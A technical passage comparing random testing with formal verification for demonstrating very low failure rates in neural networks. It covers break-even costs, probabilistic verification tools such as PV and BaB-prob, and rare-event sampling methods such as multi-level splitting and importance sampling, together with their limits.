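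They also accept that cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible since 1993. As tests get longer, however, faults in the test itself become a bigger source of doubt than chance. The software that generates the inputs may be faulty, or the program that judges the outputs may miss some failures. For example, a random number generator with 32 bits of internal memory repeats itself after at most 4.3 billion numbers. A test of 10¹⁵ inputs drawn from it would consist almost entirely of repeats, but the statistical formula would still give a bound of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

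According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most critical class of software, but states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultrahigh reliability.

### The break-even failure rate

If there is no universal limit, we can still ask at what failure rate a proof becomes the cheaper option for a given network. Let τ be the time for one test and V the time for the proof. Supporting a failure rate of p at 95% confidence takes 3/p tests, and therefore 3τ/p of computing time. The proof takes less time when V is smaller than 3τ/p, which means when

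p < 3τ / V.

The table gives the result for a proof that takes one hour. The first three test times come from Webb and colleagues' runs, and the last comes from *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*.

| Network | Time per test | Tests in one hour | A one-hour proof is cheaper below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six inputs, about 60 units | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ s | 200 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
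| Image classifier, two hidden layers of 256 units | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ s | 15 billion | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Image classifier, 2 million parameters | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ s | 5 million | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Image classifier, 152 layers | 7.1 × 10⁻² s | 51,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |

At ten inputs a second, the tiny network's threshold of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ corresponds to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is roughly where Butler and Finelli's ultrareliable region begins. Testing this network against any less demanding requirement takes less than an hour, so a one-hour proof saves time only when the requirement is stricter.

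For the 152-layer network, proof appears to become worthwhile at a much higher failure rate, 6 in 100,000. But this figure holds only if the proof finishes. For networks of this size, verifiers can at best handle small changes to single photographs, and often cannot do even that. Testing images in batches, at 3 milliseconds each, also lowers the threshold to 2.5 failures in 1,000,000.

Faster verifiers raise the threshold, even if the network and its use stay the same. Katz and colleagues needed an average of 2.7 hours per proof for the most demanding property that they could prove for most of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. These networks are smaller than the classifier in the second row, so a test probably takes no more than 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ seconds. At that speed, a proof took less computing time than testing only for failure rates below about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. The 2026 verification competition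 allowed 116 seconds per ACAS Xu query. For a proof that uses all of this time, the threshold is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, nearly a hundred times higher. The comparison is rough because the machines differ.

An engineer who stops a test halfway can still claim an upper bound on the failure rate, though it will be twice as high as planned. A verifier that runs out of time usually returns only "unknown", which supports no claim. But a finished proof establishes that the failure rate is zero, even if the requirement allowed a higher rate.

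More importantly, the formula assumes the tester knows the input distribution. Suppose a share ε of the inputs in use comes from conditions the test distribution leaves out. If the component fails on all of them, the real failure rate is about p + ε. The tiny network could pass 225 days of tests, but the resulting bound of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ would apply in use only if ε were even smaller. It is hard to imagine anyone knowing flight conditions that precisely. If the tester can vouch for the distribution only to one part in a million, testing for failure rates below that level doesn't support a stricter claim about use, even if the tests are easy to run. A proof doesn't depend on ε, as long as the set of inputs it covers includes the overlooked conditions. Proof can therefore add safety at failure rates well above the break-even point.

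### How failures become so rare

A failure can be extremely rare without having an unusual cause. It is enough for several ordinary conditions to coincide. Suppose a network has d inputs, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent of the others, and fails only if every input lies in its own interval of width 0.1. Each condition holds 10% of the time, so the failure probability is

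p = 0.1ᵈ = 10⁻ᵈ.

The number of tests for a given p does not depend on the number of inputs, but here p itself shrinks tenfold with every input added. If each test takes as long as on the tiny network, a 95% chance of finding the failure requires the following:

| Inputs that must coincide | Failure probability | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 5 microseconds |
| 6 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 0.05 seconds |
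| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 30 billion | 9 minutes |
| 15 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 years |
| 20 | 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁰ | 170,000 years |

It is easy to build a network with exactly this failure. For an input x whose interval runs from a to a + 0.1, the sum

ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − a − 0.1)

is the distance from x to the interval, and it is zero only inside. Let the network add up these distances for all d inputs, and require the total to be positive. The network violates this property exactly when all the inputs are in their intervals at once.

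A verifier can find the violation almost immediately, even with thousands of inputs. Each distance depends on only one input, so the verifier can minimize each distance separately and then check the total. Each input can lie below, inside or above its interval, so even without this shortcut the verifier would have only 3ᵈ cases to check for d inputs. For 20 inputs that is about 3.5 billion cases, far fewer than the 3 × 10²⁰ tests.

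Networks trained on data can rarely be divided into parts that can be verified separately. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 ReLUs. If a failure required each of the five inputs to lie within a particular tenth of its range, it would have a probability of 10⁻⁵ under a uniform distribution. Running 300,000 random tests would take well under a second and give a 95% chance of finding it. A verifier can need hours for the same network because of its 300 ReLUs.

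The number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of conditions that must coincide to cause a failure, while the work of a proof grows exponentially with the number of units whose state is undecided. Proof has the clearest advantage when a network is small or simply structured and can fail only when many conditions coincide. Sampling is usually the better choice for a network with few inputs and many units, unless the failure occurs only in a very narrow range of input values.

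The failure in this example matters in practice only if the 20 inputs are correlated. If they are independent, the failure has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. At ten sets of inputs a second, it would occur about once in 300 billion years, so a proof that excludes it would add nothing. In real use, however, a single cause often affects many inputs at once, as when a low sun brightens thousands of pixels together. If one such cause puts all 20 inputs in their intervals on one flight in 10,000, the failure is common, but a tester who draws the inputs independently will almost certainly never see it.

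### Objections

Engineers may be able to avoid needing a proof by relying less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for the British nuclear industry, under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000. If a plant needs more protection than that, its designers have to add a separate safety mechanism, so the software only needs a failure rate that tests can confirm. This works for an emergency shutdown, where a second, simpler device can do the same job, but not for every function of a system that has to keep an aircraft flying.

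Tests can also use rare-event methods, which steer sampling towards failures. Webb and colleagues obtained the three-minute figure while comparing plain sampling with one such method, multi-level splitting. If these methods are reliable, they can test for some failures that are too rare for plain sampling, so proof is needed for a smaller range of failures.

A low failure probability p gives no protection against an opponent who chooses the inputs, so proof could be worth the effort even for a component with a high permitted failure rate.

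Proof may also be less certain than the argument requires. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the people or programs that produce a proof can make mistakes, and that a formal description may not match the real system. If a proof is wrong, it gives no information about the failure rate. An engineer who gives a proof a 1% chance of being flawed therefore can't claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from the proof alone.

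Even so, a proof of that quality can be valuable alongside tests. Littlewood considers a complex main safety system with a simple backup. Testers have shown that the main system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000, and engineers are 99% sure, on the basis of a proof, that the backup never fails. Assume the worst about the remaining 1%, namely that a flawed backup fails whenever the main system does. If the chance of a flaw in the backup is independent of failures in the main system, the two together fail with probability at most

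10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per demand.

Testing this claim directly would take 3 million demands, compared with 30,000 for the main system's share. Littlewood considers this kind of independence more plausible than the assumption that two programs fail independently, because it concerns whether the backup has a flaw at all.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. Verifiers can now prove properties of small networks, which makes the argument for proof more relevant. It may not help with the largest networks, since a catastrophic answer from a language model could be too rare to sample and far beyond what any verifier can rule out.

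Finally, even a partial proof can bound the failure rate, contrary to the argument's assumption that a proof is all or nothing. Suppose a verifier divides the input set into regions, proves the property in some of them and runs out of time on the others. If the proved regions together account for 99.9999% of the probability, the component's chance of failing on an input is at most one in a million, and establishing this takes neither a complete proof nor any sampling.

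## The case for combining them: proved bounds on the failure probability

Those who favor combining sampling and proof see no need to choose between them, because even an unfinished proof can bound the failure probability p. Sampling can also guide a verifier's search. Some combinations give bounds that are certain to hold, while others give bounds that have a small chance of being wrong but are faster to compute or work for larger networks.

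### Adding up the regions

Probabilistic verification computes guaranteed bounds on p from the network's weights and a stated input distribution. The toy network with inputs a and b between 0 and 1 is enough to show how it works. It outputs

y = 3(4a + b) − 5 · max(0, b − a)

and violates its property when y is negative. If all points of the square are equally likely, p is 1/17, or 5.9%.

Suppose a verifier cuts the square in two at a = 1/2 and applies interval arithmetic to each half. In the right half, 4a + b is at least 2 and b − a is at most 1/2, so y is at least 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 and the half is safe. In the left half, interval arithmetic puts y between −5 and 9, so the verifier can't tell whether that half is safe. Half the probability is in the region proved safe, so p is at most 50%.

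The verifier goes on cutting the undecided half. One of the pieces it can reach has a at most 1/32 and b at least 3/4. There, y is at most 3.375 − 3.594, so every point in the piece violates the property. The piece has a probability of 1/128, which proves that p is at least 0.78%. At every stage,

P(regions proved unsafe) ≤ p ≤ 1 − P(regions proved safe),

and the gap between the two bounds is the probability of the undecided regions. The verifier stops when the gap is small enough, or when one of the bounds settles whether the network meets its requirement.

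The same regions can also give a bound on p for a different input distribution. If a is above 1/2 on 99.9% of the inputs in use, the first cut alone proves that p is at most 0.1%.

Cells on the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs are the hard ones to decide. On a grid of 64 by 64 cells, even a verifier with exact ranges would leave about 70 cells undecided, or 1.7% of the square, because the line where y changes sign runs through them. Halving the width of the cells would halve the gap between the bounds and double the number of undecided cells. With d inputs, that number grows by a factor of about 2ᵈ⁻¹ each time the gap halves. For five inputs the factor is 16, so a gap ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many cells.

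### Why counting is harder than finding

Computing p exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Ordinary verification only has to determine whether a violation exists. In the network from the NP-completeness proof, the output reaches m for every true-or-false assignment that satisfies all m clauses of a logic problem. One such assignment proves that a violation exists, and running the network once is enough to check it. An exact count has to account for every assignment, and nobody knows a general way to confirm such a count quickly.

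If we know how many solutions there are, we also know whether any exist, but knowing that one exists doesn't give us the count. A computer can quickly decide whether every worker in a large firm can have a job they are qualified for, but counting the ways to assign the jobs is #P-complete.

Approximating the count is no easier if the error must be proportional to the true value. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that no fast deterministic method can guarantee an answer within a constant factor unless P = NP. Such a method would return zero exactly when the count is zero, so it would also solve the existence problem. Sampling avoids this difficulty because its error is absolute, so after 4,603 clean draws, p may be zero or almost 1 in 1,000.

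### Proved ranges for small networks

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) presents PV, a tool that follows the procedure above with three improvements. It bounds outputs with linear functions instead of intervals, works on many regions at once, and always processes the most probable undecided regions next. All regions are boxes, because the probability of a box is easy to compute for many distributions. For independent inputs, it is the product of one probability per input.

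Boetius and colleagues ran PV on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. They checked the property that Katz and colleagues had found violated most often, which requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score. The table compares PV with ProVe_SLR, which computes the exact violation rate. The comparison treats all inputs in the region as equally likely.

| Network | Proved range after 10 seconds | Proved range after 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
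|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0.00–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

An ordinary verifier would return "violated" for all three networks, although one fails about 15 times as often as another. PV ran on an ordinary desktop computer without a graphics processor, while ProVe_SLR's times come from its developers' more powerful machine.

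At these failure rates, a bound that is certain adds little to a confidence interval, though Boetius and colleagues prefer certainty for high-risk uses. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ seconds per test, ten million random draws take 2.4 seconds. For network 4,9 they would give an upper bound of about 0.16% with a one-in-a-billion chance of error, compared with PV's 0.29% after an hour. An engineer is likely to be much less sure of the input distribution. The better reason to use PV is that it shows where the safe and unsafe inputs are, and its regions remain valid when the distribution changes.

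PV's running time depends less on the size of the network than on the number of inputs. In a test based on US census data, Boetius and colleagues checked whether networks that predict income favour one sex. On a network of ten neurons, PV took less than half an hour for seven inputs but exceeded an hour for eight, which have 2.4 billion possible combinations of values. With four inputs, the time hardly changed for networks of up to 10,000 neurons. But the larger networks predicted no better than the small ones, so their decision boundaries may have been just as simple.

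PV's bounds are guaranteed to contain p only in exact arithmetic, because the implementation does not control rounding errors. The theory also guarantees that the bounds will eventually show whether the network meets the requirement, unless p equals the limit or inputs exactly on the safety boundary have positive probability.

### Samples that guide the proof

In their work on probabilistic hulls, Li and colleagues use samples to choose better cuts. They run the network on random points in an undecided region and keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. They then fit a regression tree to these points, which divides the region through a series of yes-or-no splits on single inputs. The tree's leaves are boxes that tend to follow the boundary, and a verifier checks each one. An unlucky sample leads to poor cuts and a longer run, but it can't make the bound wrong, because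 the bound depends only on the verifier's results.

On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, this method left a gap of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, a tool that tracks sets of inputs through the layers, left a gap of 4.6 to 12.0 points and took longer on every network. In four tests on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and 100 neurons, the gap ranged from 8 to 65 points, compared with 36 to 83 for ProbStar.

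Li and colleagues also report that branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of the nine ACAS Xu networks. Their version of branch and bound always cuts a region across its longest side, while Boetius and colleagues usually choose the cut expected to give the tightest bounds, which they found works better in practice. The comparison therefore shows that choosing cuts well matters, but not that the new method is faster than PV.

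### Splitting on neurons

Splitting the input space is infeasible for an image with thousands of pixels. The leading ordinary verifiers instead split on whether a ReLU is active or inactive. Boetius and colleagues considered this promising but difficult, because the resulting regions are no longer boxes and their probabilities take a lot of computation.

Wang and Tsiotras (2025) take this approach in *BaB-prob*. They add random noise to an input and check whether the network keeps the right answer with probability at least 95%. The table gives the share of cases that each tool settled within two minutes. For BaB-prob, it shows the better of two versions. PROVEN, an older tool, computes bounds without splitting.

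| Network | Inputs | BaB-prob | PV | PROVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 57% | 7% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 3,072 | 100% | 43% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 33% | 0% | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 3,072 | 57% | 7% | 49% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 48% | 92% | 10% |

The second network has about 12.6 million weights, far more than any network in the PV experiments. Splitting on the inputs still works better for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs.

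Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method is sound if the probability of each region is exact. In their experiments, however, they estimated each probability from 100,000 random draws because exact calculation took too long. The certificates are therefore statistical, with a confidence above 99.99% in more than 99.5% of the settled cases, and the method loses its main advantage over plain sampling. If we run the network on 180 noisy copies of the input and none fails, we can claim a failure rate of at most 5% with the same 99.99% confidence.

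### Accepting some statistical error

Marzari and colleagues deliberately give up certainty. Their tool, ε-ProVe, divides the input set into boxes and tests each one by sampling, without proving anything about it. It draws 3,500 points in each box and labels the box safe if all of them satisfy the property, or unsafe if all of them violate it. If the results are mixed, it cuts the box in two and repeats the process, down to a minimum size.

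The guarantee comes from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks on tolerance limits, which here amounts to the zero-failure rule. About 3,250 points per box give 99.9% confidence that, across up to 10,000 boxes at once, at most 0.5% of each "safe" box violates the property.

ε-ProVe mapped the safe regions of a network with two inputs in 0.4 seconds, while an exact count took 234 minutes. ε-ProVe's boxes covered 78.5% of the input set, and the true safe share was 79.1%. It took a minute on a robot controller with 22 inputs and two layers of 64 units. Boetius and colleagues used it on the three networks in the first table, and its upper bounds on the failure rate were between two and five times the exact rates.

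A box labelled this way is less useful than one with a proof. The 0.5% is a share of the box's volume, so it limits the failure probability only if inputs are spread evenly within the box. If inputs are concentrated in the bad part, the box's failure rate could be anything up to 100%. Unlike PV's map, this one doesn't carry over to a new distribution.

PT-LiRPA, another hybrid, uses samples inside the proof. To bound the output, a verifier first computes a range for the value entering each neuron, and looseness in these ranges builds up from layer to layer. PT-LiRPA gets narrower ranges by estimating them from random inputs. It can certify robustness to input changes up to 3.31 times as large as earlier methods could, but its certificates are correct only with high probability.

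The spike t(x) illustrates the risk. It exceeds h/2 only on an interval of width h, so if h is tiny, a sample of a few thousand inputs will almost always miss that interval. If a later neuron computes ReLU(t(x) − h/2), a verifier that took the neuron's range from the sample would treat it as always inactive, and could then "prove" a property that the spike violates.

### A proof for each sampled point

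The hybrids described so far use samples to help a verifier. A verifier can also serve as the test in an ordinary sampling scheme. An engineer draws inputs from the distribution and uses a verifier to check whether any small change to each one alters the network's answer. This supports a guarantee that a 2025 proposal calls probably approximately global robustness, which means that, with confidence 1 − δ, no small change alters the answer for any input outside a share ε of them.

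As in plain sampling, the sample size does not depend on the number of inputs to the network. In the simplest version, 4,603 successful proofs support ε = 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. The claim covers an opponent who can make small changes to an input that arises by chance, but not one who can choose the input freely, since that opponent could pick from the share ε of inputs that the claim leaves out.

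Each test now requires a proof, though, and a proof that times out must count as a failure. With a limit of 1,000 seconds each, 4,603 proofs could take 53 days on one machine. The larger obstacle is that today's image networks are not robust enough. The narrower CIFAR-10 network discussed earlier has been proved robust on only 66% of its test photographs, so no sample size would bring ε near 10⁻³.

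### Testing only what the proof leaves open

Proofs can also tighten a PAC-style bound. Suppose a verifier has shown that a region with probability v is safe. All failures must then lie in the rest, so

p = (1 − v) · q,

where q is the failure probability among inputs outside the proved region. To show that p is at most 10⁻³ when v is 99%, the engineer only has to show that q is at most 10%. At 99% confidence this takes 44 failure-free tests instead of 4,603. The engineer may still have to draw about 4,400 inputs to find 44 outside the proved region, but the others need no test.

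PV's results for network 4,9 show how many tests this can save. After an hour, PV had proved that 0.08% of the inputs were unsafe and left 0.21% undecided. A thousand random tests among the undecided inputs would determine p to within about 0.006 percentage points at 95% confidence. Sampling from the whole input set would take about 1.5 million tests to reach the same precision.

For this network the saving is pointless, because 1.5 million tests take less than a second and the partial proof took an hour. It would be valuable if each test were a long simulation or a flight, but systems with such slow tests are usually too complicated for a verifier to cover 99% of their inputs.

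### How low the proved rates go

Of these tools, PV has proved the lowest upper bound on a nonzero failure rate, 0.29% for a network with 300 ReLUs and five inputs. ProVe_SLR's exact figure for the same network is 0.15%. The best bound from probabilistic hulls is 1.35%, for copies of the ACAS Xu networks with a different activation function. BaB-prob handled a network with 12.6 million weights, but only for a failure limit of 5% and with estimated probabilities. Plain sampling can confirm stricter limits than any of these, for a network of any size.

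More computing time will not bring these bounds down to failure rates too low to sample. If the number of regions grows with the fourth power of the precision, as it should for five inputs, running PV for one hour instead of ten seconds, or 360 times as long, should make the gap about 4.4 times smaller. The gap shrank by factors of 4.4 and 5.4 on two of the networks and by 16 on network 4,9. Even at the best of these rates, reducing the gap for network 4,9 to 10⁻⁷ would take more than a billion hours. A network with a much smaller unsafe region could be easier because there would be less boundary to cover. If a network has no unsafe region, an ordinary verifier may be able to prove that p is zero, as Marzari and colleagues confirmed for one ACAS Xu network that their own tool could only certify to within 0.5%.

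## Can rare-event methods reach what plain sampling cannot?

The argument for reserving proof for rare failures depends on sampling becoming impractical below some failure rate. Plain sampling soon becomes impractical as the rate falls. To measure a rate p with a standard error of 10% of p, an engineer needs about 100/p draws, which is 100 billion for a rate of 10⁻⁹. Rare-event methods need far fewer because they direct the sampling towards failures and then adjust the estimate to account for this.

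### Importance sampling

Take a component with one input x that follows the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose it fails when x is at least 6. The failure probability is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. In importance sampling, the engineer draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that produces failures often. Each failure then gets a weight that reflects how likely the input is in real use:

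p̂ = (1/n) Σ (D(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)) · 1[xᵢ violates the property],

where D is the input density, as before. If q is the same bell curve moved to a mean of 6, about half the draws fail, and a failure at x = 6 has a weight of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. About 690 draws are enough for a standard error of 10%.

But the engineer has to know where to move the curve. Suppose the component also fails when x is at most −4, which makes the true failure rate 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Sampling from the shifted curve produces such an input about once in 10²³ draws, so the engineer still reports 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ with a standard error of 10%. That estimate is 32,000 times too low, and nothing in the sample reveals the mistake. About 95,000 plain draws would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of these failures.

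Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this is the normal outcome when the sampling distribution covers only one of two such failure regions. They also tested the cross-entropy method, which moves the sampling distribution towards the failures found in earlier rounds. On a problem with two failure regions and true probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴, a version using a single bell curve underestimated the probability by about 50%, while its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. A factor of two hardly matters at 10⁻²⁴, but the example above shows that the error can be much larger.

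### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling for neural networks because it copes badly with many inputs. They use adaptive multi-level splitting, which needs a score s(x) that shows how close an input comes to violating the property. A violation means that s(x) is at least zero. For an image classifier, the score can be the output for the best wrong class minus the output for the right one. The method sets a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on, and multiplies the chances of getting from each to the next:

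p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_K−1).

Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, the score rises steadily with x, and the component fails only when x is above 1 − 10⁻⁹.

1. Draw 10,000 inputs and keep the 1,000 with the highest scores. They all lie above roughly 0.9, so the first factor is 0.1.
2. Copy survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold. The copies spread out between 0.9 and 1.
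3. Keep the top 1,000 again. They lie above roughly 0.99, and the second factor is also 0.1.
4. Repeat. After nine levels the threshold has reached the failures, and the estimate is 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹.

The random steps form a Markov chain, in which each position depends only on the one before. With 1,000 steps per copy, the nine levels take about 80 million runs of the network. If the steps made the copies fully independent, the standard error would be about 9%. Plain sampling would need about 120 billion runs to achieve the same error. A failure rate ten times lower adds only one level.

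If the property holds everywhere, the thresholds keep rising but never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a preset floor and report a failure probability of zero.

### The founding experiment

The tiny six-input network from Webb and colleagues' timing runs predicts whether two cars will collide. They tested splitting on 500 properties of this network. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the properties are violated and 328 hold. Plain sampling took three minutes per property with 10¹⁰ draws and found no violation for 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172, in about three seconds per run.

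Both methods also necessarily returned zero for the 328 true properties, which have no violations. The eight rare cases are the important result. If 10¹⁰ draws missed them, their failure rates are probably below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Splitting found their violations in a small fraction of the computing time.

Finding a violation is easier than measuring its rate, though. Webb and colleagues could accurately check their splitting estimates against plain sampling only for failure rates above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, where plain sampling still works. In that range, the two methods agreed closely when splitting kept the top tenth of inputs at each level, but keeping a quarter or a half introduced a bias that grew as failures became rarer.

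Results on image networks were similar. For two small classifiers, one of handwritten digits and one of CIFAR-10 photographs, five billion plain draws took about 20 minutes, while splitting took a few minutes. For a network with two million parameters, five million plain draws took an hour and splitting took 5 to 15 minutes. The estimates matched wherever plain sampling could measure the rate, but five million draws are too few to measure rates much below one in a million. Splitting needed more random steps on the photographs than on the digits to produce equally accurate estimates.

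In a further experiment, Webb and colleagues tracked the robustness of a digit classifier as it was trained with its developers' method for increasing robustness. They set the floor at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Training against changes of up to 0.1 of the brightness scale also made the network more robust to changes of 0.2, but after about 20 rounds it became less robust to changes of 0.3. The training method's certificates could not be used to detect this decline, because computing them for the larger changes exhausted the graphics processor's memory. Splitting could therefore compare networks where this proof method failed, although nobody has an independent way to check an estimate near 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

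### Right on average, wrong almost every time

In theory, splitting is unbiased, meaning that the average of many independent runs approaches the true rate, but this does not guarantee that a single run will be close to it. If the component in the example above also fails on an isolated interval of width 10⁻⁶ near x = 0.3, its true failure rate becomes about 10⁻⁶. Scores just outside the interval show no sign of this failure.

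In 99% of runs, all of the first 10,000 draws miss the interval. The survivors then lie above 0.9, and they can't get back to 0.3 in small steps because the method rejects every point in between. The estimate is 10⁻⁹, a thousand times too low. In the other 1% of runs, a draw lands in the interval, its copies replace the other draws at each level, and the estimate is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. The average is about 10⁻⁶, as the theory predicts, but an engineer who runs the method once will almost certainly report a rate far too low.

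Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turn splitting into a test with a stated confidence. Their method keeps a small set of inputs and, at each step, replaces the lowest-scoring one with a new input that scores higher. If every replacement is an independent draw from the inputs above the current threshold, the number of steps needed to reach a failure follows a known distribution. They can then calculate how many steps without a failure are needed to claim, at that confidence, that the probability of failure is below a given limit.

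With two inputs at a time, the test needs 64 steps to show at 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻¹⁰. Each step typically takes about 50 runs of the network, so the whole test takes about 3,200 runs, compared with 46 billion under the zero-failure rule.

However, each replacement starts as a copy of a surviving input and then takes about 50 random moves, so the replacements are not independent draws. The guarantee becomes exact only as the number of moves grows without limit. Suppose the component fails only in the interval near 0.3, while the score still rises towards x = 1 without reaching zero. With only 3,200 runs, the test would certify a failure rate below 10⁻¹⁰ more than 99% of the time, although the true rate is 10⁻⁶.

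A better choice of steps can't remove this weakness for every network. If the inputs are divided into a billion regions of equal probability, a method that makes n runs visits at most n of them, so at least one region has a probability of n/10⁹ or less of being visited. If the network fails only in that region, the method gets the same outputs and gradients as it would from a flawless network until a run lands there. To rule out a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence without further assumptions, the method needs at least 950 million runs, compared with three billion for the zero-failure rule.

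Any saving beyond that factor of about three depends on an assumption about where the failures are. This limit doesn't apply to a verifier, because a verifier analyzes the weights.

### Simulated rockets and racing cars

Even failures that a chain can reach may be hard to explore if they form an awkwardly shaped region. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues make three changes to splitting to address this. They replace the hard thresholds with a penalty that grows with distance from failure, so a sample can pass through safer cases on its way to a failure. They use the gradient of the safety score to choose the steps. They also train an invertible neural network to transform each intermediate distribution into one close to a normal distribution, which is easier to explore and to compare with the next.

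The method estimates the failure rate of a whole simulated system. In one test, 100 numbers describe the wind, and strong gusts can push a landing rocket off a pad with a radius of 15 metres. In another, neural networks use images to steer a racing car on tracks that depend on 24 random numbers.

A third test, MountainCar, uses a neural controller to drive a small car up a hill. Earlier researchers had formally verified the controller for every starting position in a given range, provided the car starts at rest. When the car starts with a small random speed, which the proof does not cover, the controller fails about 16 times in a million.

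Each method had the same budget of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000 for a full estimate. The table gives the typical error over ten trials as a percentage of the true rate, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error.

| Test | Failure rate | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
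| Rocket, second design | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing car, first network | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing car, second network | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did worse than plain sampling on MountainCar, where the failures form a thin, irregular region that the chains explored poorly. On the racing cars it was hardly better than plain sampling. Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error in every row, and its estimates distinguished the two racing networks, whose average scores were almost identical (903 and 899). The errors for the racing cars include only the spread between trials, because two million plain runs were too few to measure the true rates precisely.

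Sinha and colleagues also prove that the mean squared relative error is at most 2KD/N, where K is the number of intermediate distributions, N is the number of samples at each stage, and D measures how poorly neighbouring distributions overlap. But the proof assumes a large N and well-mixed chains, so the bound does not cover an isolated failure that no chain reaches. The researchers tested the method only down to failure rates around 10⁻⁵, because they needed plain sampling to find the true values.

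### Upper bounds that rest on the shape of the failures

Arief and colleagues obtain an upper bound on the failure rate by assuming that failures are monotone, meaning that if a scenario causes a failure, so does every scenario at least as extreme in every input. Each safe run then shows that all milder scenarios are safe too. The method counts all remaining scenarios as failures, so it cannot underestimate the rate.

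The method then calculates the probability of this enlarged failure set. It trains a ReLU network to learn a simpler boundary that still encloses the whole set. An exact optimiser finds the most likely failure in each part of the set, and importance sampling uses one normal distribution for each of these points. The method can't overlook a part of the enlarged set because the optimiser searches the network's formula instead of sampling from it.

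In a driving example, a human driver brakes and accelerates at random 15 times in a minute, and an automated car has to follow without crashing. The method needs about 1,000 simulations, which take 400 seconds, to check whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸. Plain sampling would take 3.7 months.

However, the automated car follows a standard formula for keeping its distance and is not a learned component. Its failures are plausibly monotone, since harder braking by the car in front should make a crash more likely. Monotone failures are much less plausible for a neural network. The three-ReLU spike described earlier breaks the monotonicity assumption, because it violates its property at x = a + h but not at any x beyond a + 2h. For a photograph, it is unclear what a "more extreme" pixel would be.

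*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) acknowledges that the bound holds only under certain conditions, which could limit its practical use. Its own method also uses a neural network to design the importance sampling, and needs 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

### Work since 2024

Several recent methods search for the failure regions before measuring them. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks, which look for small input changes that fool the network, to place the sampling distribution. Tit and Furon acknowledge that the estimate depends on how well the attacks work, and that the method can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

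Researchers in engineering reliability still treat separate failure regions as a difficult case. In a two-input example with three regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) finds that an earlier method misses the third region and gives a biased estimate. A sampling distribution with heavier tails helps because it tries distant inputs more often. To find separate regions, *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines importance sampling with a series of thresholds, and *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses several trained sampling distributions that repel one another. These methods are less likely to miss a region, but they don't give an upper bound on the probability of a failure region that no sample reaches.

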